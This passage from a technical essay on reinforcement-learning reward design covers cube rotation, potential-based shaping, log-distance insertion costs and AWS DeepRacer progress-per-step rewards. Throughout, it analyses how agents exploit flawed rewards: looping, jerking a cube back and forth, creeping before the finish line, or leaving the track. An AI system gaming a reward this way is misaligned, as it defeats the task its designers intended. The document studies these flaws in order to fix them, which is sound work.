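| Away in 3 steps, back in 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Without limits, the rewards around any closed loop add up to zero. Limiting gains can only lower that total, so the hand can't gain by going in loops. But if losses are limited, the total can rise above zero, and the hand can earn 0.2 every four steps by jerking the cube away and bringing it back slowly. With gamma at 0.99, repeating this forever gives a discounted return of about 4.9, while turning the cube to any one target gives at most 3.14. Clipping the reward to the range from −0.1 to 0.1 has the same flaw.

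(With a discount, a loop that begins with an approach does earn slightly more than zero, because the loss comes a step later. Gaining 0.1 and then losing it is worth 0.001. Staying at the closer angle is worth the full 0.1, so the loop is still a bad choice.)

In the extreme case, the agent is rewarded for approaching the goal and loses nothing for retreating. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent on a bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and rode in small circles without ever arriving. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tests such a reward on small grid mazes. No agent learned the task in any of the 20 runs, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells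 earns up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1.

The DLR group kept the one-sided limit and dropped the inverse angle. Pitz, Röstel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Shape-Conditioned Agent for Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation of Various Objects*, use

min(previous angle − angle, 0.1) − 8 × (increase in distance) − a penalty for bent joints

At 10 commands per second, turning faster than 1 radian per second adds no extra reward. The limit is meant to make the hand turn objects slowly and under control, which helps the policy transfer from simulation to a real hand. If the distance is in metres, a slip of 10 centimetres subtracts 0.8 from the reward, as much as 0.8 radians of turning adds. The hand reached success rates of around 90 percent even on shapes it hadn't trained on, so a change reward can be enough without an inverse-angle stage before it.

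*Learning Time-Optimal and Speed-Adjustable Tactile In-Hand Manipulation* (2024), from the same group, removed the limit to see how fast the hand could turn the object. The paper gives two reasons why the policy moves quickly even though the total reward for one target is fixed. Later rewards are discounted, and the policy doesn't receive the time as an input, so as far as it can tell, the episode could end at any step, before it earns the reward for the remaining angle. In simulation the hand averaged about 2.0 radians per second. Adding a reward of 0.09 for every step within the tolerance raised the average to about 2.5. This is a level reward, but holding the object in place doesn't delay the next target, which arrives at a set time.

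The group then restored the limit to control the hand's speed, with mixed success. With a limit equivalent to 1.5 radians per second and 5 seconds to spare, the hand averaged only 1.18. With a limit of 0.75 and 2 seconds to spare, it averaged 0.85, giving up some reward to finish early. The group could adjust the speed once the policy received the remaining time as an input. Giving it the target speed instead had no effect.

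### Potential-based shaping

The DLR angle term is the whole incentive to turn the cube. Designers more often add a change reward to a task reward that they want to keep, such as 1 for reaching the goal, and they want the addition to leave the optimal policy alone. The addition with this guarantee, introduced earlier, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*:

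F = gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and Φ is called the potential. The factor gamma makes the sum telescope in spite of the discount. The first step contributes gamma × Φ(s₁), the second subtracts Φ(s₁) with a discount of gamma, and the two cancel. After N steps, only

gammaᴺ × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

remains. In an endless episode with a bounded Φ, the first part shrinks to zero and the second doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so, as Forbes and colleagues explain, the action that was best before is still best.

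According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even for a potential that changes during training. But the cancellation makes F useless as the only reward. With Φ = −angle and no task reward, every policy has the same return, θ₀. The DLR reward leaves out gamma, so some policies have a higher return than others.

When episodes end, the Φ(s_N) term can change the optimal policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000 × gamma and entering the second is worth 100 + 10 × gamma, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever gamma is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting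 Φ to zero in the state where an episode stops. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero doesn't work, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

Grześ also applies the rule to episodes that stop at a step limit, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat a time-out as an interruption and keep the ordinary potential there. With their limit of 324 steps, this leaves an error of at most gamma³²⁴ × |Φ|. That is about 0.04 with gamma at 0.99 and potentials around 1. With a potential of 10,000 it would be about 385, which is more than most task rewards.

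Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that when a task gives reward only at the goal, setting final potentials to zero gives every episode that misses the goal the same return, however close it came. They keep nonzero final potentials to guide exploration, accepting that this can change the optimal policy. To get the final policy, they train a second learner on the original reward, using the same experience.

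### One over the distance as a potential

In exact arithmetic, potential-based shaping with Φ = 1/(d + ε), where d is the distance to the target, keeps the steep signal of the inverse distance without changing the optimal policy. The table uses gamma = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 metres, which makes Φ 10,000 at the target.

| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m to 0.995 m | 1.000 | 1.005 | −0.005 |
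| 1 m to 0.9 m | 1.00 | 1.11 | +0.10 |
| 0.1 m to the target | 9.99 | 10,000 | +9,890 |
| Standing at the target | 10,000 | 10,000 | −100 |

Standing still at the target incurs a penalty of 100 per step. The discounted penalties for staying forever total 9,900, which cancels the 9,890 reward for arriving and leaves −10, the negative of the potential at the start. The agent loses nothing by staying, but success is heavily penalized under a learning algorithm that looks only a few steps ahead.

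In the top row, the agent gets a negative shaping reward even though it moves closer. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this happens with a positive potential Φ whenever the increase in potential is smaller than (1 − gamma) × Φ/gamma. With the inverse distance as the potential and gamma at 0.99, the agent has to cut d + ε by more than 1 percent per step to get a positive shaping reward. Negative potentials such as −d have the opposite fault and reward small retreats.

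Float32 causes further trouble, because adjacent numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. Suppose the reward includes a penalty of 0.0004 per step for running a motor. Subtracting it from the 9,890 for arriving leaves that number unchanged, and the penalty also disappears from the agent's estimates. Near the target, shaping puts the estimated return of every action close to −10,000, so two actions that differ by 0.0004 get the same estimate, even though one is still better by the theorem.

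On a parked step the cost might survive. If the program computes gamma × Φ − Φ before adding the task reward, it adds −0.0004 to −100, where float32 numbers are fine enough to keep it. But rounding the product gamma × Φ can already have put an error of up to 0.0005 into the −100. A different formula avoids subtracting two large reciprocals. For an unguarded distance that changes from d to d′,

1/d′ − 1/d = (d − d′)/(d × d′)

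and with the guard and the discount the shaping reward becomes

F = (d − d′)/((d + ε) × (d′ + ε)) − (1 − gamma)/(d′ + ε)

For a motionless agent, the progress part is now exactly zero, and the remaining part is −100, accurate to about seven digits. The rearrangement helps only a little at the current ε. Moving a micrometre at the target changes Φ by about 100, so an error of 0.001 matters only if the task reward is very small. If ε were 0.00000001, Φ would reach 100 million, where float32 numbers are 8 apart, and the rearrangement would matter much more.

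The new formula doesn't correct errors in d. Five metres from a simulator's origin, adjacent float32 coordinates are about 0.0000005 metres apart, so a distance of 0.0001 metres, computed by subtracting two such coordinates, can be wrong by about 0.5 percent. With the guard, Φ is then 5,000 with an error of up to 12. This error distorts single rewards, but it cancels over a path if the program uses the same stored distance when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, because the cancellation works for any potential, including a slightly wrong one. Storing the offset from the target directly would avoid most of this error.

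Without a guard, the formula still divides by zero at the target. When both distances are extremely small, their product d × d′ can also round to zero, which gives 0/0 if the agent hasn't moved. A small task reward is still lost to rounding when the program adds it to a shaping reward of 9,890. To prevent that, the designer needs a smaller potential or a number format with more digits.

### The same optimum, different learning

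A reward that preserves the optimal policy can still make that policy harder to find. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps an estimated return for every action in every state. Müller and Kudenko build on the known result that adding a fixed potential to Q-learning has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting estimates. Choosing Φ = 1/(d + 0.0001) therefore has the same effect as adding 10,000 to the starting estimates at the target. If standing there actually gives no reward, each update with a learning rate of 0.1 and gamma at 0.99 reduces that 10,000 by only 0.1%, so it takes about 9,200 updates to fall to 1.

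Episodes that end at the goal cause the opposite problem. The final potential has to be zero, so the reward for the last step is the task reward minus Φ(s). Müller and Kudenko show that with a goal reward of 1 and starting estimates of zero, the step into the goal looks attractive at first only if the potential before it is below 1. An inverse-distance potential is above 1 throughout the last metre. An agent that docks from 10 centimetres away gets 1 − 10 = −9, and early in training it may learn to avoid the dock.

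Even adding a constant to the potential can decide whether an agent learns in time. In one of Müller and Kudenko's tests, an agent had to cross a square grid for a reward of 1 at the far corner. They tried several constants with several starting estimates, and for each estimate, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that adding a potential built from a designed reward didn't help their robots.

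Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials in 9-by-9 mazes where a wall or a strip of lava had a single opening. The agent saw only the cells near it. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. They scored each run by its average success rate over training, from 0 to 1.

| Lava maze | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
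|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 7-by-7 view | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Score, 5-by-5 view | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Early deaths, 7-by-7 view | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| Early deaths, 5-by-5 view | 19% | 58% | 43% |

The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent through the opening, which agents without shaping often failed to find. The early deaths occurred because the potentials were negative and the rule about final states set the potential to zero at death, so falling into lava counted as an improvement. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards have the same discounted sum whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that still acts almost at random hasn't learned that yet.

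In the maze with a wall and a 5-by-5 view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and went round in loops, while all 10 runs without shaping succeeded. Because the potential was negative, the agent received a small reward at every step, even when it stood still. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this small reward was the cause and shifted the potential by a constant so that standing still was penalized, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They suggest that the agent may be unable to estimate its returns when the potential depends on parts of the maze it can't see, or that the automatic rescaling of rewards during training may have caused the failures, but they tested neither explanation.

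## Fitting parts together: the logarithm of distance

A robot that pushes a peg into a tight hole has to be accurate over the last few millimetres. A reward of −d increases only slightly over that distance, and a reward of 1/d can become so large that the other reward terms hardly matter. The logarithm lies between the two. *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search* (Levine, Wagener and Abbeel, 2015) used it on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The PR2 learned to stack tight-fitting Lego blocks, thread wooden rings onto a peg, push the wheels of a toy aeroplane into their slot, put a shoe tree into a shoe and screw caps onto bottles. In each task, a learned controller set the torques of one arm's seven joints 20 times a second.

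Levine and colleagues wrote the objective as a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better:

cost = w × d² + v × log(d² + α), with w = v = 1 and α = 0.00001

Here log is the natural logarithm. Two further terms penalise fast joint movements and large torques. The distance d measures how far two or three points on the held object are from their target positions, so it covers tilt as well as position. The program puts the errors of all the points into one vector and takes its length, so if three points are each off by 1 millimetre, d is about 1.7 millimetres. The paper doesn't give a unit for d, and the numbers below assume metres.

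### Why the squared distance wasn't enough

Levine and colleagues call d² alone "generally inadequate" because it penalises small errors too little. With w = 1, removing the last 5 millimetres of error reduces the penalty by 0.000025 per step, about as much as moving from 10 centimetres to 9.99. If the extra torque needed to push the part all the way in added 0.0001 per step, the optimal controller would leave the part sticking out.

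A larger weight doesn't solve this. With w = 50,000 the last 5 millimetres would be worth 1.25 per step, but the penalty for an error of 10 centimetres would be 500, and the start of the movement would dominate the total. The log term also makes the last 5 millimetres worth 1.25, the same as the move from 10 centimetres to 5.3.

Levine and colleagues kept the squared term to bring the object near its target quickly. When the two terms have equal weights, the squared term contributes little. Its slope is 2d, while the slope of the log term is about 2/d outside the last centimetre, so the log term is steeper at every distance below one metre. At 10 centimetres, the slope is 0.2 for the squared term and 20 for the log term.

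### The guard as a tolerance

The constant α is an epsilon guard, and with it the log term bottoms out at log(0.00001) = −11.5. The slope of the log term is

2d/(d² + α)

which is zero at the target, peaks at d = √α and then declines. For α = 0.00001 the peak is at 3.2 millimetres and its height is 1/√α = 316 per metre. Closer in than that, the curve is a bowl, much like a quadratic. Farther out it is concave, so each millimetre of progress saves more than the one before.

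| α | Half-width of the bowl (√α) | Log term at the target | Steepest slope | Saving from the last millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 mm | −9.2 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 3.2 mm | −11.5 | 316 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 1 mm | −13.8 | 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.1 mm | −18.4 | 10,000 | 4.6 |

Making α a hundred times smaller lowers the floor by only 4.6, whereas the guard on the cube's inverse angle directly set the largest reward. Changing α mainly affects the width of the bowl, and therefore how much precision is worth pursuing.

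Levine and colleagues therefore advise choosing α from the desired distance to the target. They also sketch an automatic rule that puts the curve's inflection point, where it changes from bowl-shaped to concave, at the tolerance. For the cost above, that means α = tolerance², or 0.000001 for a tolerance of 1 millimetre. In both places they print log(d + α) instead of log(d² + α), probably by mistake, because log(d + α) is concave at every distance and has no inflection point.

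Under this rule the guard is part of the task specification, so a programmer shouldn't just make it as small as the number format allows. The guard also has a unit, so if d were in centimetres, the same 0.00001 would mean a tolerance of 0.03 millimetres. Because d combines several points, a bowl of 3.2 millimetres corresponds to a shift of 1.8 millimetres for an object with three points.

The learning algorithm also needs the guard, because it approximates the cost near each sampled state by a quadratic, using the local slope and curvature. With the guard, the curvature of the log term at the target is 2/α, or 200,000, compared with 2 for the squared distance. Without the guard, that curvature would be undefined.

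### One exact step and one bad one

The log term also changes which of two movements is better. Suppose one controller has errors of 0 and 2 centimetres in two time steps, and another has an error of 1 centimetre in both.

| Errors | Sum of d² | Sum of log(d² + α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 cm | 0.0004 | −11.51 − 7.80 = −19.31 |
| 1 cm and 1 cm | 0.0002 | −9.12 − 9.12 = −18.23 |

The squared-distance term is lower for the even errors, but only by 0.0002. The log term is 1.08 lower for the uneven errors, so their full cost is lower.

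This depends on α. For errors of 0 and 2e against e and e, adding logarithms amounts to multiplying their arguments, so the comparison is between

α × (4e² + α) and (e² + α)²

and the first is smaller when e² is greater than 2α. With α = 0.00001 the switch comes at e = 4.5 millimetres. Errors of 2 and 2 millimetres therefore beat errors of 0 and 4, as they would under a quadratic. Raising α to 0.0001 moves the switch to 14 millimetres and reverses the result in the table.

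For a slot that accepts errors of up to 3 millimetres, the uneven controller is better, since it has the part in place half the time and the even one never does. For a slot that accepts 15 millimetres, the even controller is better, since it has the part in place at both steps and the uneven one at only one. Setting α to the square of the tolerance ranks the controllers correctly in both cases. The same calculation applies when the errors are random. With α at 0.00001, a controller that fits the part exactly in half its trials and misses by 2 centimetres in the rest has a lower expected cost than one that always misses by 1 centimetre.

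Levine and colleagues give a related reason for the concave part, saying that it makes their algorithm converge faster and more precisely at time steps already close to the target. Their ring controller spends extra time lining the ring up above the peg before pressing down, which is consistent with a cost under which an exact fit later can make up for some distance now. But friction between the ring and the peg is very high, so a quadratic cost might have produced the same behavior.

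### Results on the PR2

Each task took 20 to 25 trials on the robot. Training lasted about ten minutes, and the arm was moving for three or four of them. After every few trials, the algorithm fitted simple local models of how the torques moved the arm, then computed a better controller that stayed close to the previous one.

Levine and colleagues tested two of the tasks with the lower block or the peg displaced from its expected position. Some of the controllers had trained with random displacements. They ran five trials per condition.

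| Successes out of 5 | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego, trained without displacement | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lego, trained with 2 cm displacements | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Lego, straight planned path | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained without displacement | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained with 2 cm displacements | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ring, straight planned path | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They also trained a neural network to imitate controllers for four Lego positions. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials at those positions and in all 25 trials at five new ones.

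These are good results for so little practice, but they don't isolate the effect of the log term. The planned path involved no learning, so the gap in the table is evidence for learned control in general. Levine and colleagues don't report a controller trained on the squared distance alone, and they don't vary α.

Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, reused the cost for tasks in which the PR2 had to track objects with a camera. They weighted the squared distance by 0.001, the log term by 1 and the squared torques by 0.01. The squared-distance term therefore becomes as steep as the log term only at d = 32, so it is almost irrelevant if d is in metres. The robot pushed a Lego block to within 0.9 centimetres of its target on average, scooped a bag of rice into a bowl in 9 of 10 trials and hung a loop of rope on a hook in 60 of 70. Without vision,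 the corresponding results were 4.6 centimetres, 0 of 10 and 7 of 70. Because this comparison is between using vision and not using it, it doesn't test the logarithm either.

Finn and colleagues don't state α, and in their version it would be hard to read as a tolerance, because d combines points on the gripper with feature points that a neural network finds in the camera image. The same α therefore applies to both millimetres in space and positions in an image. An error in the target's position also matters more when so much of the gain lies close to the target, so it helps that they averaged the target features over fifty images.

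### Logarithms in simulated assembly

*IndustReal* (2023) trained a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes with this reward:

reward = −log(average distance of 1,000 points on the peg from the surface of a correctly inserted peg)

Distance to a surface suits pegs better than distance between matching points. It penalises a rectangular peg with the wrong rotation, but not a round peg turned about its axis, because that turn doesn't affect the fit.

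The printed formula has no guard against zero, so the reward is infinite at a perfect fit. It also averages signed distances, which are positive outside the surface and negative inside. If a peg is slightly off to one side, the positive and negative distances nearly cancel, and the logarithm can be huge or undefined even though the peg isn't in place. The text instead describes a root-mean-square distance, which is zero only at an exact fit because squaring removes the signs.

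The policy trained with the log reward succeeded in 88.6 percent of trials, averaged over five runs of 1,000 trials each. Three rewards based on other distances, without a logarithm, reached 1.8, 15.4 and 54.2 percent. Because the log reward also used a different distance measure, these results don't isolate the effect of the logarithm. A fair test would add a reward that uses the same surface distance without the logarithm. Other training choices mattered about as much. With the log reward fixed, success ranged from 32.4 to 88.6 percent depending on how the starting height of the peg changed during training.

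The high score didn't carry over to a wider range of parts. *AutoMate* (2024) ran the IndustReal method on 100 different assemblies, and it averaged 38 percent. AutoMate's own method averaged 82 percent by also rewarding the robot for following disassembly paths in reverse. IndustReal combines several techniques, so its low average can't be attributed to its reward alone.

The formula is still in use. NVIDIA lists a newer version of the IndustReal code for Isaac Lab. The developer leondavi (2025) submitted a memory fix to Isaac Lab that contains the line `sdf_reward = -torch.log(sdf_reward)`. That line adds no constant, so any safeguard against taking the logarithm of zero has to be in the code that computes the distance.

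### What a logarithm can't repair, and bounded alternatives

Taking the logarithm of the distance changes the size of the reward at each distance but not which of two distances is rewarded more. *InsertAnything* (2026) describes how a robot can reduce the distance to the target without inserting the part, by lowering it beside the block that contains the hole. If the part rests 30 millimetres from its target and must pass through positions 50 millimetres away to get into the hole, every reward that increases with closeness is lower at those positions.

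The logarithm does shorten the time it takes to recover that loss. Suppose the detour takes 20 steps at 50 millimetres. The robot then recovers the loss after 5 steps in the hole if the penalty is log(d² + 0.00001), 14 if it is d, and 36 if it is d². In a short episode, staying beside the hole could therefore be optimal under d² but not under the logarithm. The logarithm helps only once the agent has discovered the detour.

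Other designers get a steep signal near the target from functions with an upper limit. *ConCent* (2026) includes a hand-designed insertion reward as a baseline, and its term for horizontal alignment is

A × exp(−d/100 mm) + B × exp(−d/10 mm)

The first part guides the block from far away, and the second takes over in the last centimetre or two. Neither can exceed its weight, so the term needs no guard. With both weights at 1, errors of 0 and 2 centimetres give a reward of 2.95, while errors of 1 and 1 give 2.55, so the uneven pair scores higher, as it does under the log term. But these exponentials don't level off near zero error, so they favour uneven errors however small the errors are. The designer must also choose two scales and two weights for each task, and *ConCent* proposes a reward based on contact events partly to avoid that work.

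An upper limit can also leave too little reward for the final approach. *PolicyIK* (2026), which trains robot arms to reach exact poses, reports that each of its bounded tracking terms changes by at most 2 percent of its range within the last millimetre. The log term with α = 0.00001 has the same weakness. It gains 6.9 between 10 centimetres and the target, but only 0.10 of that comes in the last millimetre. Reducing α to 0.000001 would increase the gain in the last millimetre to 0.69, out of a total of 9.2.

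*PolicyIK* instead divides the error by the tolerance in its precision terms, one of which gives a reward only when the arm beats its best accuracy so far for the current goal. Like the change rewards for the cube, that term doesn't reward staying in place. Without a separate reward for holding the pose, policies more often came within the tolerance and then left it. The log cost is a level reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward for holding the pose.

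## Racing a model car: progress divided by elapsed time

Dividing by elapsed time causes different problems from dividing by a distance, because a distance is smallest at the end of a task, while elapsed time is smallest at the start of an episode and grows whatever the agent does. A good example is AWS DeepRacer, an Amazon Web Services racing programme in which entrants write their own reward function in Python and train a driver for a 1:18 scale car in a simulator. The last championship took place in 2024, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS DeepRacer*, but many of the reward functions are still online.

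AWS documents the values that a reward function can read. One is the car's progress, the percentage of the track completed, from 0 to 100. Another is the number of steps, which counts the actions taken so far. Chung (2020), in *A Short Ride on AWS DeepRacer 2020*, puts the rate at about 15 steps per second. An entrant who wants fast laps has an obvious formula to try:

reward = progress / steps

### What entrants and AWS wrote

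Entrants often combined this ratio with other terms. *Breaking in to the Top 10 of AWS Deepracer Competition* (2020), by an entrant with the handle mickqg, uses

2 × progress × speed² / steps

from step 10 onwards. For the first nine steps, the reward is speed² times a factor that falls from 1 on the centre line to 0 at the edge of the track. A small bonus for steering nearly straight at top speed applies throughout. A community repository from 2021, *aws deepracer worksheet*, gives its largest weight, 30 out of 100, to a term for good progress relative to steps.

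Neither AWS's sample code for progress and steps nor any of the four longer examples AWS publishes elsewhere divides by steps. The sample gives 1 per step, plus 10 at every hundredth step if the car is ahead of the pace for a 300-step lap. This reward has no singularity, but without a discount it favors slow driving. At constant speed, a lap of 150 steps earns 160, one of 299 steps earns 319 and one of 600 steps earns 600.

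The sample's bonus also has little effect if the discount is strong. An answer in the forum thread *updated reward function to speed up but not working as expected* gives the default gamma as 0.9 and warns that a bonus of 10 every 50 steps would have no visible effect on most training updates. At that gamma, the bonus is worth 0.05 from 50 steps away, while the steady reward of 1 per step is worth about 10. The entrant in that thread had also compared progress on a scale of 0 to 100 with a fraction between 0 and 1, so the car nearly always got the bonus.

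### A slow lap earns as much as a fast one

Suppose a car drives at constant speed and finishes in N steps. After t steps its progress is 100t/N, so the reward, progress / steps, is 100/N at every step, and the N rewards add up to 100. Without a discount, a lap of 100 steps and a lap of 1,000 steps have the same return.

A car can earn more than 100 by starting fast and then slowing down. If it reaches 99 percent at step 100 and creeps until step 1,000, with its progress still at about 99, it earns an extra

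99/101 + 99/102 + … + 99/1000 ≈ 99 × ln(1000/100) ≈ 228

Crossing the line at step 101 would have earned only 0.99. The total reward has no upper limit, because each further tenfold increase in time adds another 228. The ratio is the car's average speed since the start, so a car that was fast early on keeps earning from that speed after it slows down.

A DeepRacer car can't always drive that slowly, since the entrant chooses the available speeds. Chung's first car could drive at 0.33, 0.67 or 1 metre per second. If such a car covers half the lap at top speed and the rest at a third of that, it takes twice as long as at full speed and earns 146 instead of 100 (ignoring the time it needs to slow down).

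With mickqg's speed², a constant-speed lap earns about 200 × speed², which is 1,800 at 3 metres per second and 200 at 1, so the car no longer gains by crawling. But the term still rewards speed that doesn't move the car along the track. If the car weaves at full speed through the second half and lengthens its path there by 20 percent, it earns about 118 more from this term. The model reached 14-second laps, which mickqg considered good enough for the upper quartile of the leaderboard, so it clearly hadn't learned to stall. The top ten needed laps under 10 seconds. In *Part 2*, mickqg replaced the reward with one for following a racing line, so it's hard to say how much the ratio contributed to the plateau.

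Rewarding the current speed has a similar flaw. At constant speed, speed times the number of steps is proportional to the length of the track, so a fast lap again earns the same total as a slow one. An answer in the thread *how to increase the speed of a deep racer car* claims that such a reward makes the car go slower. That is true if the designer adds any fixed amount per step, but not if the reward is speed alone. Chung points out that the car could also collect this reward by driving in circles, if it had enough room.

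### Discounts and time limits

A discount breaks the tie between constant-speed laps in favour of the faster one, but it doesn't remove the incentive to stop short of the finish. The last two columns of the table show the return from step 101 onwards for a car that has reached 99 percent at step 100.

| Gamma | 100-step lap | 200-step lap | Finish at step 101 | Creep until step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
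| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 | 228 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 91 | 0.99 | 175 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 43 | 0.99 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.99 | 9.1 |

Even with a gamma of 0.9, creeping is worth nine times as much as finishing. Delaying the finish by one step is better for any gamma above about 0.01, because the car gets 99/101 instead of 100/101 now, then nearly the same reward again one step later.

The discount limits how early the car should slow down. A slower step slightly lowers every later ratio, but it lets the car collect rewards for longer. Suppose a car would otherwise finish the lap in 100 steps. With no discount, making one step slightly slower increases the return if that step is among the last 63. With gamma at 0.99, it must be among the last 52, and with gamma at 0.9, among the last 21. This may be why the ratio worked tolerably in a competition where the default gamma was 0.9.

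A time limit caps the reward for creeping but doesn't remove the incentive. A car that waits at 99 percent earns an extra 108 if the episode stops at step 300, and an extra 68 if it stops at step 200. With either limit, the car does best to wait just before the line until the episode ends.

### Small denominators at the start

AWS documents the step count's range as starting at 0, so a reward function that ran at step 0 would divide 0 by 0. From step 1 the ratio is finite, but early steps have far more weight than later ones. Suppose the simulator already counts 1 percent of the lap at the starting position. That offset adds 1 to the first reward and only 0.01 to the hundredth. Over 100 steps it adds 5.2, including 2.9 in the first ten. If the offset varies between episodes, it adds noise unrelated to the driving.

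Measuring time in seconds instead of steps makes these numbers larger. At 15 steps per second, the first step ends after 0.067 seconds, so the offset adds 15 instead of 1. The whole ratio also becomes 15 times as large relative to any other terms. If the program first reads the clock after a millisecond, before the first step ends, the same offset gives a reward of 1,000. In *AWS DeepRacer reward functions and stuffs*, the entrant calls time the ideal reference but adds that the DeepRacer console doesn't allow reward code to import it.

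The usual fixes are to add a constant to the step count or to leave out the first few steps, as mickqg did. Both reduce the effect of the offset. The table shows how they affect the rest of the reward when rewards are not discounted.

| Reward | 100-step lap | 200-step lap | Extra for creeping at 99% until step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| progress / steps | 100 | 100 | 228 |
| progress / (steps + 10) | 76 | 85 | 219 |
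| progress / (steps + 1,000) | 4.7 | 8.9 | 59 |
| progress / steps, from step 10 | 91 | 95.5 | 228 |

All three repairs break the tie in favor of slower laps. A fast lap has fewer steps, so it loses a larger share of its reward when the early steps count for less. The guard of 1,000 reduces the extra reward for creeping to 59, but it reduces the reward for a fast lap by a larger proportion, so creeping is now worth about twelve laps instead of two. The guards fix a problem with the first few denominators, but creeping earns extra reward because the program adds up the ratio at every step.

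### Rewarding the ratio once, or charging for time

One alternative is to give the ratio only once, when the episode ends. A lap of 100 steps then earns 1, a lap of 200 steps earns 0.5, and the car that creeps until step 1,000 earns 0.099. But if the car also gets the ratio when it leaves the track, a short sprint can earn more than a full lap. A car that drives off at the first bend after 10 steps, having covered 15 percent of the lap, earns 1.5. The reward should therefore apply only to completed laps. The car will then rarely receive it early in training, and with gamma at 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 100 is worth about 0.00003 at the start of the lap.

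The other reformulation avoids division. At each step, the car gets a change reward for its progress, like the one for the cube, minus a fixed price c for the time:

reward = progress now − progress one step ago − c

Without a discount, the return is the final progress minus c times the number of steps. With c = 0.5, a lap of 100 steps earns 50 and a lap of 200 steps earns 0, while creeping at 99 percent progress until step 1,000 earns −401. An offset of 1 percent at the start can add at most 1 to the return.

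If the per-step penalty c is too high, the car does best by ending the episode. With c = 0.5, a car early in training that covers 0.3 percent of the lap per step loses 0.2 at every step, so it loses least by leaving the track immediately. Mickqg had this problem with the penalties in the racing-line reward, and warns in *Part 2* that with negative rewards the "car tends to suicide", especially when the model it starts from is unstable.

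In other racing tasks, the length of the episode removes this danger. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) rewards each lap with a constant minus the lap time, without a discount. Every race has the same number of laps, so the race with the lowest total time has the highest return.

*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewards progress along the centre line since the previous step, with no explicit penalty for time, so the time pressure comes from the discount factor, gamma. According to the paper, maximising this reward closely approximates minimising lap time if gamma is high enough, but a low gamma biases the agent towards short-term gains. Suppose a car can gain 1 percent of progress now by entering a bend too fast, but loses 2 percent twenty steps later. With gamma at 0.9, the later loss counts as 0.24 percent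 and the car should take the gain, while at 0.99 it counts as 1.64 percent and the car should brake. To counteract the short-term bias, the reward also penalises contact with the wall according to the car's kinetic energy.

### Finding the right price

Werner Dinkelbach published a method in 1967 for maximising one quantity divided by another without dividing during the optimisation. For the car, let P be the progress in an episode and T its duration. The aim is to maximise E[P]/E[T], the expected progress divided by the expected time. Call the best achievable value c*. Then for every policy

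E[P]/E[T] ≤ c*

and since E[T] is positive, multiplying by it gives

E[P] − c* × E[T] ≤ 0

E[P] − c* × E[T] is zero for policies that achieve the best ratio and negative for all others, so a policy maximises this expression exactly when it maximises the ratio. Without discounting, the expression is the expected return of the reward above with c = c*.

Nobody knows c* in advance, but the designer can search for it by setting c to the ratio of any policy, finding the best policy for that c, and using that policy's ratio as the next c. The old policy has a return of exactly zero when c is its own ratio, so the best policy for that c has a return of zero or more, and its ratio is at least as high. When the best return is zero, c equals c*.

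This example has three drivers. A careful driver always finishes in 200 steps. A fast driver finishes in 120 steps on 80 percent of runs, and otherwise leaves the track at step 60, halfway round. A sprinter always leaves the track after 10 steps, with 15 percent of the lap done. Putting a car back on the track takes another 100 steps, which count as time.

| Driver | E[P] | E[T] | Ratio | Return, c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.703 | c = 5 |
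|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 80 | 0 | −41 | −900 |
| Fast | 90 | 128 | 0.703 | 77 | 26 | 0 | −550 |
| Sprint | 15 | 110 | 0.136 | 4 | −40 | −62 | −535 |

When the time penalty is set to the careful driver's ratio of 0.5, the fast driver has the highest return. The penalty is then set to the fast driver's ratio of 0.703. No driver has a return above zero at that penalty, so the search ends. A penalty of 0.1 would have favoured the careful driver, and a penalty of 5 the sprinter.

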